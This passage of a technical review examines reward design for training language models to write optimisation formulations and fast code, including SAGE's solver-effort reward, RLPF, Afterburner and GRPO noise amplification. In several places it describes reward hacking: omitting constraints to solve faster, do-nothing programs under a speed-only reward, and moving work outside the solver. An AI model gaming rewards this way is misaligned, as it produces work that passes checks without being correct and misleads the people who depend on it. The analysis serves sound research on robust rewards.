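Training with the rubric shortened runs by about a tenth and raised the share of issues solved by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points over training on tests alone. For the smaller model, part of that gap arises because training on tests alone made it slightly worse. With the rubric, it improved on its starting point by only 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 issues.

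The remedy brings back the learned judge that verifiable rewards were meant to avoid. The fixed gap keeps the judge from ranking a failure above a success, but it doesn't limit the judge's influence when all the runs in a group pass. If half of those runs have slightly higher rubric scores than the rest, GRPO gives the higher-scoring half advantages of about +1 and the others about −1. A policy that has learned to get high scores from the judge would gain most in these groups.

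Han and colleagues report no human check of their judge, and other experiments give reason for caution about using a model to assign rewards. When Wang and colleagues used a learned reward model to train over several turns, training collapsed. Kumar and colleagues tried a language model's critique as the reward, and the policy's HumanEval score fell from 78.6% to 76.3%.

Shortening runs doesn't require a judge, since a program can count steps. VeRPO, for example, can multiply the reward for success by a factor below 1 for every turn used. This wouldn't improve the quality of the patches, which the SWE-TRACE experiments don't measure separately from whether they pass the tests.

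## SAGE, a reward for formulations that solve quickly

SAGE's training reward scores correct formulations higher when the solver has less work to do. In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (ICML 2026), the model also learns from several solved formulations of each problem and has to state its approach before it writes a formulation.

### Several solved strategies per problem

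A *modelling strategy* is a general approach to choosing a formulation's variables. For a delivery route that visits six cities and returns to its start, one strategy uses a yes-or-no variable for each road the vehicle might take, with constraints that forbid separate loops. Another uses a variable for each city's position in the route. In a third, the vehicle carries an imaginary cargo and drops one unit at each city, which also rules out separate loops.

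SAGE's developers had DeepSeek-R1 propose three strategies for each training problem and write the reasoning and a Gurobi program for each. They kept the programs that ran and returned the known answer, and used a language model to remove duplicate strategies. They checked 50 of its comparisons by hand and agreed with about 87%. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate about 100,000 of these examples, and trained it further with GRPO on about 8,000 more, with a group size of eight.

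The reward can't reinforce a formulation that the policy never writes. Training the policy first to imitate examples of several strategies should make the less common ones more likely to turn up in a group of eight.

SAGE first states a strategy, then writes out the mathematical model, checks it, and writes the code. The GRPO update weights the strategy tokens by 2, the model tokens by 1.5 and the rest by 1, because the strategy constrains everything after it. But the weights are fixed, so they don't reflect where an error occurred. If a good strategy fails because of a typing error in the code, the strategy tokens are still penalised twice as heavily as the tokens in the faulty line.

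### The efficiency term

The reward is the sum of three parts. The format part gives 0.2 for each of five required elements. The outcome part gives:

- 0 if the code fails;
- 0.2 if the solver reports that the model is infeasible;
- 0.4 if it returns a wrong solution;
- 1.0 if the solution matches the known answer.

Only a response with an outcome of 1.0 can earn the third part,

$$R_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \tanh\left(\frac{M}{\alpha}\right),$$

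where $M$ measures the solver's effort and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the reward falls from 1 towards 0 as the effort grows. For linear programs, $M$ is the number of iterations and $\alpha$ is 15. For MILPs, $M$ combines the number of nodes, meaning the subproblems in branch and bound, with the *optimality gap*, the relative distance between the best plan found and the solver's best bound.

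The developers give the two MILP quantities equal weight and list scaling constants of 5 for the nodes and 1/3 for the gap. The simplest reading is that the program divides each quantity by its constant and that $\alpha$ is 1, so

$$M = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{gap}}{1/3} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{nodes}}{5}.$$

If the program reads the gap after the solver has finished, the gap is practically zero and the reward depends only on the node count. For the two site formulations, plain branch and bound needs three nodes with A and one with B, so $M$ is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

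| Response in the right format | Format | Outcome | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes | 1 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Model is infeasible | 1 | 0.2 | none | 1.20 |
| Wrong value | 1 | 0.4 | none | 1.40 |
| Formulation A | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| Formulation B | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

The effect on training depends on the other programs in the group. The table below compares a group with one wrong program and a group in which all eight are correct.

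| Group of eight | Advantages with the efficiency term | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × A, 1 × B, 1 wrong value | A +0.31, B +0.74, wrong −2.62 | A +0.38, B +0.38, wrong −2.65 |
| 7 × A, 1 × B | A −0.38, B +2.65 | all 0 |

In the first group, each sample of B is reinforced more than twice as strongly as each sample of A, but there are six samples of A. If the policy stored a separate score for each formulation, A's score would still rise faster. The policy would learn nothing from the second group under a pass/fail reward, but with the added term, training makes B more likely and A less likely. The term should therefore have most of its effect on problems that the policy already solves nearly every time.

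The efficiency reward also barely distinguishes between slow formulations. It is about 0.0001 at 50 nodes and zero at 50,000, so a single wrong program in the group is enough to make the difference negligible. When every program in the group is correct, GRPO's rescaling enlarges small differences, and a difference of one node can produce as large an update as a difference of thousands.

Efficiency rewards can also make false passes worse. Suppose a formulation omits a whole-number requirement, happens to return the right value, and solves as a linear program in 5 iterations. Its efficiency reward is 0.68, while a correct formulation that needs 12 nodes gets 0.17. Leaving out a requirement usually makes a problem easier to solve, so when the value check misses the omission, the faulty formulation tends to get a higher reward than the correct one.

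Work outside the solver doesn't count. A program could search for the answer in Python and pass Gurobi a trivial model. It could also spend minutes building a model that solves in seconds, as one program did in EfficientOpt.

### What the accuracy ablation can establish

On cleaned versions of eight benchmarks, SAGE averaged 80.3%, compared with 72.7% for SIRL and 68.1% for DeepSeek-R1, its own teacher. The developers then removed one component at a time:

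| Version | Average of eight benchmarks | MAMO Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| No stated strategy during reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| No efficiency term | 77.4% | 72.1% |
| Equal weight on all tokens | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 69.4% |

Without the efficiency term, the model solved about 34 fewer of the 1,676 problems, including 14 fewer in MAMO Complex. It did slightly better on MAMO's easy problems.

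The drop of 2.9 points, from 80.3% to 77.4%, probably overstates the effect. When the developers sampled answers from the full model five times, it averaged 79.0%, so the 80.3% was slightly lucky. Measured from that average, the drop is 1.6 points. The developers give a spread of 1.84 points for the average, but this is the mean of the eight benchmarks' separate standard deviations. If the benchmarks vary independently, the average varies by only about 0.8 points, so the 1.6-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

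Each version appears to have been trained only once, and repeated sampling doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. A small increase in the weights on the strategy and the model, from 2 and 1.5 to 2.5 and 1.75, lowered the average to 77.5%, about the same as removing the efficiency term did.

Even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with efficiency. The efficiency term raises the reward for a correct answer from 1.0 to as much as 2.0, while a wrong value still earns 0.4 and a crash earns 0. Partial credit for a wrong value thus falls from 40% of the reward for a correct answer to as little as 20%. This can change which programs training favours. In a group with two correct programs, two wrong ones that run and four crashes, the wrong programs earn more than the group's average without the efficiency term, so training makes them more likely. If each correct program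 earns an efficiency reward of 0.9, the wrong ones fall below the average.

A control run could give every correct answer the same fixed bonus, regardless of the solver's effort. If it matched the full model's accuracy, the gain would come from the larger reward for correct answers rather than from rewarding faster solving.

### More kinds of correct formulation

SAGE also writes a wider range of correct formulations than SIRL. Its developers took 16 samples per problem and counted the distinct designs among the correct ones, on problems that all the compared models could solve:

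| Distinct designs per problem | SAGE | SIRL | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 2.33 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Constraints | 2.31 | 1.91 | 2.03 |
| Objectives | 2.08 | 1.74 | 1.81 |

SAGE's lead over SIRL is 19% to 29%. Part of it may come from accuracy, since a model with more correct samples among its 16 has more chances to produce a second design. The training examples probably also contribute, because they contain several strategies for the same problem.

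Sampling more designs can turn up slower ones. In one example, two people with 8 and 7 available hours divide their time between two projects. SAGE's first answer has four continuous variables, one for each pair of person and project. The second design, which appeared only with more sampling, splits the time into single hours and has 30 yes-or-no variables. SAGE's developers rate it as less efficient. The slow formulation does no harm if a user can time all the correct ones and use the fastest, but an efficiency reward should discourage it.

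### Whether SAGE's formulations solve faster

For the speed test, the developers chose seven problems that SAGE, SIRL and DeepSeek-V3 could all solve reliably, including a knapsack, a diet and a transport problem. They enlarged the data in steps up to eight times the original size and made five sets of data at each step. SAGE's formulations took less time and fewer iterations at every size, and its lead grew with size. At the largest size, the average formulations looked like this:

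| | SAGE | SIRL | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 205.7 | 197.8 | 191.8 |
| Constraints | 100.6 | 117.2 | 116.8 |
| Nonzero coefficients | 503.9 | 543.3 | 520.2 |

SAGE's formulations had 14.2% fewer constraints than SIRL's and 4% more variables. The developers think the sparser constraints explain the formulations' speed, although size predicted solving time poorly in EfficientOpt.

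These are small problems. At eight times its original size, the transport problem has 16 origins, 16 destinations and 256 variables. In the one case with published times, an aircraft assignment problem, SAGE's formulation took 0.0063 seconds and DeepSeek-V3's took 0.0186. Both have the same 384 variables, but DeepSeek-V3 added 384 constraints requiring each variable to be nonnegative, which Gurobi applies by default.

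Both formulations took 29 iterations, so the solver probably did the same search on each after presolve deleted the extra constraints. A reward based on iterations would score them equally, and one based on nodes probably would too. A model could therefore hardly have learned this difference in speed from SAGE's efficiency reward. The case also shows that a formulation can have far fewer constraints without being stronger.

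More importantly, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. SAGE has twice as many parameters as the SIRL model it was tested against, started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and was trained to imitate 100,000 examples from a strong teacher model. DeepSeek-V3 is a general model with no special training in optimisation. Any of these differences could explain why the models write different formulations.

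The ablations could have tested the efficiency reward, but they report only accuracy and the share of programs that run, with no solving times for the model trained without that reward. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* therefore gives evidence that SAGE writes faster formulations than two other systems on seven small problems, but not that the efficiency reward is the reason.

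A better test would measure how long correct formulations take to solve when they come from SAGE after imitation alone, after reinforcement learning without the efficiency term, and after the full training. If the imitation-only model's formulations solved as quickly as the fully trained model's, the speed would come from the examples it imitated. EfficientOpt's tasks would suit this test because their solving times are long enough to differ clearly.

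### Where to measure the solver's effort

SAGE needs a measure of solver effort that reflects the formulation and is hard to exploit. A reward for problems that are hard to solve needs one too. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write test problems for solvers. The policy earns more reward when the solver works harder, which it can easily achieve by writing an ordinary problem badly.

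A reward based on the gap between the relaxed and the true optimum would make formulation A of the site problem (66 against 10) look very hard and formulation B look trivial. Singla and colleagues therefore measure the gap only after presolve and the first round of cuts, by which point the solver has usually tightened A.

Their hardness score is

$$H = 0.25 \min\left(1, \frac{|z^* - z_{\text{cut}}|}{0.1\,|z^*|}\right) + 0.75 \min\left(1, \frac{\log N}{\log 5000}\right),$$

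where $z^*$ is the true optimum, $z_{\text{cut}}$ is the bound after the first cuts and $N$ is the number of nodes. If the solver repairs formulation A completely, $z_{\text{cut}} = 10$ and $N = 1$, so the score is 0. A problem with a remaining gap of 3.5% and 391 nodes scores 0.61.

The logarithm also keeps large node counts apart, where SAGE's scale does not:

| Nodes | SAGE's efficiency reward | Node part of the hardness score, before weighting |
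|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 |

An efficiency reward could use the same scale turned upside down, so that cutting the nodes from 5,000 to 500 would still earn something.

Singla and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if a problem is infeasible, has extreme coefficients, or ties many continuous variables to a single yes-or-no variable, as A would if its customers' shares were continuous. A separate term rewards the policy for keeping to the requested size, so it can't raise the node count just by writing bigger problems.

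They illustrate the danger with an earlier model trained on a reward measured with the open-source solver HiGHS before it added cuts. The model wrote problems with loose, aggregated constraints and left 67% to 95% of the variables without an upper limit. HiGHS solved at most 6% of these problems without branching, while Gurobi and SCIP, another open-source solver, solved between a third and over half. With its first cuts switched off, SCIP needed 8 to 10 times as many nodes, which suggests that much of the difficulty was a weakness that good cuts repair.

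Tightening the loose constants left HiGHS's node counts unchanged on all 1,715 problems, so they were not the main cause. The model also differed from the later ones in its prompt and solver, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the point of measurement.

With the later reward, which used SCIP, the larger model raised the median node count on facility location problems by 1.7 to 5 times over the untrained model. Singla and colleagues then solved the same problems with HiGHS and Gurobi, and the trained model's problems were still the hardest in nearly every size range. The results cover three families of problems with at most 500 variables, and one family, multiple knapsack, stayed easy for every model.

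SAGE already meets part of this standard. Gurobi normally runs presolve and its first cuts before it branches, so a node count does not favour B over A if Gurobi repairs A before branching. That is reasonable for someone who uses Gurobi, but it makes the reward depend on one solver's abilities, and a formulation that Gurobi repairs may be slow in HiGHS. SAGE also transferred its models to HiGHS and OR-Tools, but again measured only accuracy, which averaged 67.0% and 62.4% respectively.

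### When fewer nodes take longer

A node count leaves out how long each node takes. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) timed three expert formulations of the travelling salesman problem on 100 hard instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The solver solved none of the instances using the formulation with the tightest known relaxation, but all 100 using a simpler one from 1978, in 8.3 seconds on average. The tight formulation has so many extra variables and constraints that even its relaxation is slow to solve, yet a reward for a small gap or few nodes could push a policy towards it.

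The facility location results are a similar reason for caution about A and B. The standard aggregated formulation links customers to a site as A does, and the disaggregated one as B does. On the hard instances, the aggregated formulation took an average of 87 seconds to solve and the disaggregated one 113, so a reward for tight relaxations would have favoured the slower formulation. This doesn't contradict the analysis of the simple site problem, because these problems also limit each site's capacity.

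### Searching for a formulation instead of training

Yuan and colleagues use running time itself as the measure, but they don't train a model on it. Their system, FormuEvo, searches for a fast formulation of one type of problem at a time. It starts with eight candidates from a language model and runs for five rounds, as follows:

- Gurobi solves 100 small instances with each candidate, and the system rejects any candidate whose values don't match the known optima, after one attempt at repair;
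- the system ranks the rest by average running time and keeps the best eight;
- a language model reads the solver's statistics and suggests why a candidate is slow, for example because its relaxation is weak;
- a language model combines or changes good candidates to produce eight new ones.

The final test uses larger instances that played no part in the search. The table gives geometric mean times in seconds on the hard sets, so a few very slow runs don't dominate the results. StepORLM is a language model trained in optimisation modelling by reinforcement learning, with feedback on correctness and on its reasoning steps.

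| Problem | Best expert formulation | StepORLM | FormuEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 8.3 | 173.9 | 3.9 |
| Job scheduling | 17.7 | 18.7 | 15.4 |
| Bin packing | 1.4 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Facility location | 87.3 | 104.8 | 44.3 |
| Quadratic assignment | 37.8 | 600 (time limit) | 34.5 |

FormuEvo beat the best expert formulation on all five, though only slightly on job scheduling and quadratic assignment. Its largest reported speed-up, 5.5 times, was on a mathematical olympiad puzzle with only four test instances.

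StepORLM's times are as expected for a model trained without regard to speed. But ORLM, which learned only by imitating worked examples, was also slow, taking 92.6 seconds on the travelling salesman problem. Slow formulations can therefore come from the examples as well as from the reward. Yuan and colleagues did not test SAGE, so we don't know where it would fall in the table.

The search suits a company that solves the same type of problem every day. The language model costs \$2 or \$3 per problem type, but the system also needs instances with known optima and must time up to 48 candidates on 100 of them. If each run took 0.3 seconds, about the time of the best expert formulation on the small travelling salesman instances, the timing would take 24 minutes of computing. At 4.4 seconds saved per hard instance, the company would recover that time after roughly 330 solves. SAGE is trained once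 and then writes a formulation for any new problem text without a search.

Like SAGE's efficiency term, the search favours any candidate that saves time by leaving out a constraint, unless one of the 100 instances exposes the omission.

Running time alone also provided limited feedback. Without the language model's diagnosis of the solver's statistics, FormuEvo's average running time on the hard travelling salesman instances rose from 3.9 to 6.5 seconds. On job scheduling it rose from 15.4 to 18.0 seconds, slightly worse than the best expert formulation. SAGE's policy likewise gets only a number for the solver's effort, which doesn't show whether the model's relaxation, symmetry or size was at fault.

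## Rewards for fast programs

A training program can time an ordinary program directly, whereas SAGE's efficiency term has to rely on solver effort. It could then give a higher reward to the faster of two correct programs, but on most tests every correct program is fast.

Suppose the task is to count the runs of consecutive entries in a list whose sum lies between two limits. A simple program adds up every run, and a list of $n$ numbers has $n(n+1)/2$ of them. A better program keeps the running totals in sorted order and finds the matching ones by binary search, which takes about $n \log_2 n$ steps. If each step takes a tenth of a microsecond and Python needs 20 milliseconds to start, the running times are:

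| Length of the list | Every run | Sorted totals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.02 ms | 20.01 ms |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | 21 ms |
| 100,000 | 500 s | 0.19 s |

On the list of 20 numbers, the two programs' running times differ by a hundredth of a millisecond, far less than either program's time varies from one run to the next. Small inputs are often enough to check correctness, so many test suites contain little else. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses contest problems whose original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, with 95% taking less than 0.145 seconds.

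### Tests long enough to time

Chambon and colleagues started from 12,275 problems in DeepMind's Code Contests collection and reran the collection's human solutions to confirm which were correct. For each problem, a language model then wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and each program supplied 15 candidate tests. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. This added about 430,000 tests of correctness and 353,000 longer tests of speed.

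Removing unsuitable problems left 2,723. To be used for training on speed, a problem also needed correct human solutions whose running times differed enough. With the speed tests, 48.2% of the problems met this requirement, whereas at most 3.8% would have met it with the original tests. That left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. Training instead on problems that failed the requirement lowered the model's rate of writing fast, correct programs by more than 40%.

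Run times also had to be measured more reliably. On the training machines, programs compete with the language model for computing time. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs there, the programs' rank among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They therefore ran the tests on separate machines that isolate each program, and corrected for periods when those machines were slow. A program's rank then moved by only about 3 points between measurements.

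### Correct and in the fastest 30%

The simplest speed reward gives a correct program a higher score the lower its average running time. Training with this reward helped little, even on the new tests. Afterwards, 21.7% of Qwen 2.5 7B's attempts were correct and ranked in the fastest half of human solutions, compared with 20.6% after pass/fail training on the same tests. Its overall correctness was 43.1%, compared with 46.9% after pass/fail training.

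A threshold worked much better. The training program ranks a candidate's time on each speed test among the human solutions' times, then averages the ranks. A correct program whose average rank is in the fastest 30% earns 1. Every other program earns −1, even if it is correct.

Chambon and colleagues tested this reward on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Meta's code model CWM. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct and how often it was also fast enough.

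| Model and training | Correct | Correct, fastest half | Correct, fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, pass/fail, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 7B, pass/fail, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 7B, speed threshold | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 32B, pass/fail, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 32B, pass/fail, new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 32B, speed threshold | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
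| CWM 32B, pass/fail, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B, pass/fail, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, speed threshold | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

The fair comparison is with the runs that used a pass/fail reward on the new tests, because better tests alone improve both correctness and speed. Compared with those runs, the threshold still raised the share in the last column by 10 to 14 points. In repeated runs, a single run's score on this measure had a margin of error of about 1 to 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Among the 7B model's correct programs, the share in the fastest 30% rose from 20% to 41%.

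Chambon and colleagues say that correctness stayed stable, which is true relative to pass/fail training on the original tests. Relative to pass/fail training on the new tests, Qwen 32B lost 4.3 points. One possible reason is that the threshold gives a correct but slow program the same −1 as a wrong one, so on a hard problem where the policy can only find a slow solution, the reward doesn't encourage it to find any. Results from a graded reward, which gives wrong programs −1 and correct ones a stepped score between 0 and 1, are consistent with this explanation. With the graded reward, Qwen 32B was correct in 59.6% of attempts and in the fastest 30% in 21.8%, so it kept most of the gain in speed and lost almost no correctness.

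A plain time limit did nearly as well as ranking. With a limit of 0.5 seconds per speed test, 47.3% of the 7B model's attempts were correct and 17.5% were in the fastest 30%. With a limit of 2 seconds, only 10.6% were in the fastest 30%. A pass/fail reward can therefore teach speed if slow programs fail its tests, but someone has to know which limit separates slow programs from fast ones.

The results carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. Chambon and colleagues compared each model's median correct program with the one the same model produced after pass/fail training on the original tests. CWM's program was faster in 82.9% of comparisons after training with the speed threshold, and in 69.3% after pass/fail training on the new tests. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 72.9% and 72.5%, so the speed threshold added almost nothing to the gain from the new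 tests. Correctness fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points across the three models. For CWM, nearly half of that drop appeared with the new tests alone.

### Mostly faster input and output

Most of the speed came from implementation details rather than better algorithms. Chambon and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, compare the fastest of CWM's 20 samples after speed training with the fastest after pass/fail training. In 47% of the 174 pairs it could classify, the speed-trained program was faster because it read input or wrote output more efficiently. In another 34%, it was faster because of small optimizations such as tighter loops or fewer temporary lists.

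Only 13% of the pairs showed an advantage that grows with the input, like the gain from searching sorted totals instead of adding up every run. The fastest human solutions had such an advantage over the pass/fail model's programs in 22% of cases. The judge may have missed some improvements. It picked the faster program only 68% of the time, and Chambon and colleagues suspect that the pairs it couldn't classify contain more changes of algorithm, since faster input and output is easy to spot.

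The reward is the same for all these kinds of improvement. If a program spends most of its time reading input, faster reading can put it in the top 30% as effectively as a new algorithm, and the policy is more likely to find the simple change by chance.

### Adding speed to correctness, or requiring both

Chambon and colleagues also tried summing separate rewards for correctness and speed. A fast but wrong program can then earn a higher reward than a slow but wrong one. The table compares this with rewards that count speed only if the program is correct. The graded reward here is continuous, unlike the stepped version used for Qwen 32B.

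| Reward | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: fastest 30% | CWM 32B: correct | CWM 32B: fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for correct and fast | 46.2% | 19.1% | 70.2% | 30.9% |
| Three levels: wrong, correct, correct and fast | 47.6% | 17.8% | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| Graded speed score for correct programs | 47.6% | 12.7% | not run | not run |
| Correctness and speed added | 35.8% | 15.1% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
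| Speed alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | not run |

Rewarding speed alone made the policy collapse, presumably because a program that does nothing finishes quickly. Adding the two rewards together lowered the 7B model's correctness by more than ten points but CWM's by only two, and CWM's programs were just as fast as with the single threshold. CWM writes fewer wrong programs, so it may have had fewer chances to learn that fast but wrong programs are rewarded.

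The graded score did worse on speed than the simple threshold. Chambon and colleagues think the threshold filters out timing noise. The size of the reward may also matter. Crossing the threshold adds 2 to a program's reward, while the graded rewards of two correct programs can differ by at most 1. When Chambon and colleagues narrowed the graded score's range from 0–1 to 0.5–1, the share in the fastest 30% fell further, from 12.7% to 10.4%. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a narrower range weakens the incentive for speed.

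The most successful reward in these experiments is therefore as coarse as pass/fail, with only two values, but a program must be both correct and fast to receive the higher one.

### What to compare a program with

Ranking needs many human solutions per problem. Other systems compare a program with one or two others.

An early example is Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, who used a single human solution. Let $T_c$ be the running time of the candidate and $T_r$ that of the human reference. A program that passes all the tests earns

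$$0.5 + 0.5 \min\left(\left(\frac{T_r}{T_c}\right)^k, 1\right),$$

where $k$ sets how sharply the reward falls for slower programs. A program that fails a test earns −0.3, and one that doesn't compile earns −0.5. After training, four models of about 7 billion parameters solved more problems, and 61% to 72% of their correct programs were faster than before. But the programs typically ran for about a millisecond, and the average time fell by between 0.5% and 11%.

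Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, use two references, a plain baseline with running time $T_b$ and an expert program with running time $T_r$. The main part of the reward is the share of the gap between them that the candidate closes:

$$\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

A correct program earns at least 0.15. It gets a further 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. A wrong program earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether it compiles and runs.

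Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, need no reference program, because they compare each correct sample with the other correct samples for the same problem. They count the instructions that the processor executes, which vary less than time. If a program needs $N$ instructions, and the slowest and fastest correct samples need $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$, its reward is

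$$1 + \frac{\ln(N_{\max}/N)}{\max\left(1, \ln(N_{\max}/N_{\min})\right)}.$$

The slowest correct program earns 1 and the fastest at most 2. A program that fails a test earns 0.

In *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025), the model receives an existing program and tries to improve it, usually over several rounds. If the input program takes $T_{\text{in}}$, the speed score is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{T_{\text{in}} - T_c}{T_{\text{in}}}\right).$$

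The total is a weighted sum of this score, a format score of 1 or −1, and a correctness score. The correctness score is 1 for repairing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a correct one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one unrepaired, and −1 for breaking a correct one.

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert program takes 2 seconds, and Afterburner receives the baseline as its input. The table uses $k = 1$ for ACECode, equal weights for Afterburner, and instruction counts proportional to time. The six programs form the group for the instruction-count reward.

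| Program | ACECode | RLPF | Instruction count | Afterburner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.1 s | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Correct, 20 s | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Correct, 10 s | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| Correct, 6 s | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Correct, 2 s | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.77 | 2.16 |
| Correct, 1 s | 1.00 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 2.22 |

ACECode and RLPF stop rewarding further speedup once a program is as fast as the reference. Under the instruction-count reward, a program can always score higher by getting faster, but its score depends on which other samples happen to be in its group. Afterburner's formula rewards speed even when the answer is wrong. With equal weights, a program that stops after a tenth of a second with a wrong answer gets a slightly higher reward than a correct one that takes 20 seconds.

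### What these rewards achieved

Du and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, and its share of correct programs rose from 47% to 62% over ten rounds of revision. On 8.0% of the problems, its solution was faster than every human one. On another 7.3%, its solution was correct but slower than every human one, compared with 0.3% for the untrained model. The untrained model solved far fewer problems, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Among correct programs alone, the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%.

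Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the model's wider exploration. The speed score may also contribute. If the input program crashes after a hundredth of a second, a correct repair gets a speed score of almost exactly −1 whether it takes one second or ten. On such inputs the reward does not train the policy to write fast repairs.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. The prompt includes the baseline program, so returning it unchanged would count as correct. Even so, the untrained model was correct on 11.1% of the tasks, mostly because its output didn't compile.

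| Training | Correct | Faster than the baseline | Correct programs that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 74% |
| Pass/fail | 50.0% | 31.7% | 63% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 84% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 85% |
| RLPF without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% | 78% |
| RLPF without credit for partial progress | 39.5% | 31.1% | 79% |

The clearest evidence is in the last column, where at least 78% of the correct programs beat the baseline in every run with a reward for speed, compared with 63% after pass/fail training.

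The effect on correctness is much less certain. Removing a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert lowered correctness by almost 15 points, to well below the pass/fail run, which also had no such bonus. Chance is a likely explanation, since there was only one run per reward and the test tasks come in families of near-identical problems. The RLPF model solved 141 of the 143 tasks in ten families and 26 of the other 163. Whether a model learns a single family of 16 tasks therefore changes its score by about five points.

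Some of the speed gains are also tiny. Of the 142 programs that beat the baseline, 27 did so by less than 5%. On a separate benchmark, EffiBench-X, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both models solved.

### How GRPO enlarges a one per cent difference

Suppose all eight samples for a problem pass the tests, and four of them need 1% fewer instructions than the rest. The instruction-count reward gives the four slower samples a reward of 1.00 and the four faster ones 1.01. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 2. The same rescaling can enlarge a one-node difference in SAGE's efficiency reward.

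RLOO skips the rescaling and compares each reward with the average of the other samples' rewards, so it keeps the two cases apart:

| Rewards in the group | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| four at 1.00, four at 1.01 | −1.00, +1.00 | −0.006, +0.006 |
| four at 1, four at 2 | −1.00, +1.00 | −0.57, +0.57 |
| one failure at 0, four at 1.00, three at 1.01 | −2.65, +0.37, +0.40 | −1.00, +0.14, +0.15 |

In the first group, GRPO penalises four correct programs as strongly as it would penalise failures in a group where half the programs fail. If the 1% difference is measurement error, which four it penalises is random. As with SAGE, a single failure in the group hides the difference, so the problem should grow as the policy improves and more groups have no failures.

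Timing noise can give even identical programs different rewards. Under RLPF, a copy of the baseline earns 0.15 if it is timed as slightly slower than the baseline and just over 0.16 if it is timed as slightly faster. If four of eight identical copies are timed as slower and four as faster, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of about −1 and +1, respectively. Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training.

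Feng and colleagues observed a decline in correctness that fits this account. Their 7B model's programs gained speed more quickly with GRPO than with RLOO, but their correctness began to fall after five to ten rounds of GRPO training, while it held steady with RLOO. At the end, the GRPO model solved 87.5% of the 256 problems in the Mercury benchmark and the RLOO model 89.9%, a difference of only six problems. The GRPO model had the better speed score, 79.2 against 76.0.

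Rounding the reward before GRPO uses it also kept correctness stable. With rounding to one decimal place, rewards of 1.00 and 1.01 both become 1.0, so the group has no effect on the model. But rounding can fail near a boundary. Rewards of 1.04 and 1.06 become 1.0 and 1.1, which GRPO again turns into −1 and +1.

Feng and colleagues trained their final model first on pairs of better and worse programs, mostly to improve correctness, and then with RLOO to improve speed. It solved 90.8% of the Mercury problems with a speed score of 79.0, so it was about as fast as the GRPO model and more often correct. They also report that larger test inputs, chosen to separate fast algorithms from slow ones, raised the speed score and lowered correctness. The size of this effect is unclear because the results they report without such inputs are identical for two different starting models, which suggests a copying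 error.

Chambon and colleagues dealt with noise at several points:

- they subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation;
- they use larger training batches, which raised the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60%;
- they discard samples that are more than 30 training steps old, because the timing machines may have been faster or slower then.

Their threshold also limits noise, since a small timing error changes the reward only for programs near the cutoff for the fastest 30%. For those programs, though, it changes the reward by the full 2 points.

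Counting the instructions a program executes avoids much of the noise in timing it, but the count only approximates running time. Two programs that execute the same number of instructions get the same score, even if one spends far longer waiting for data from memory.

### Programs that exploit the timer

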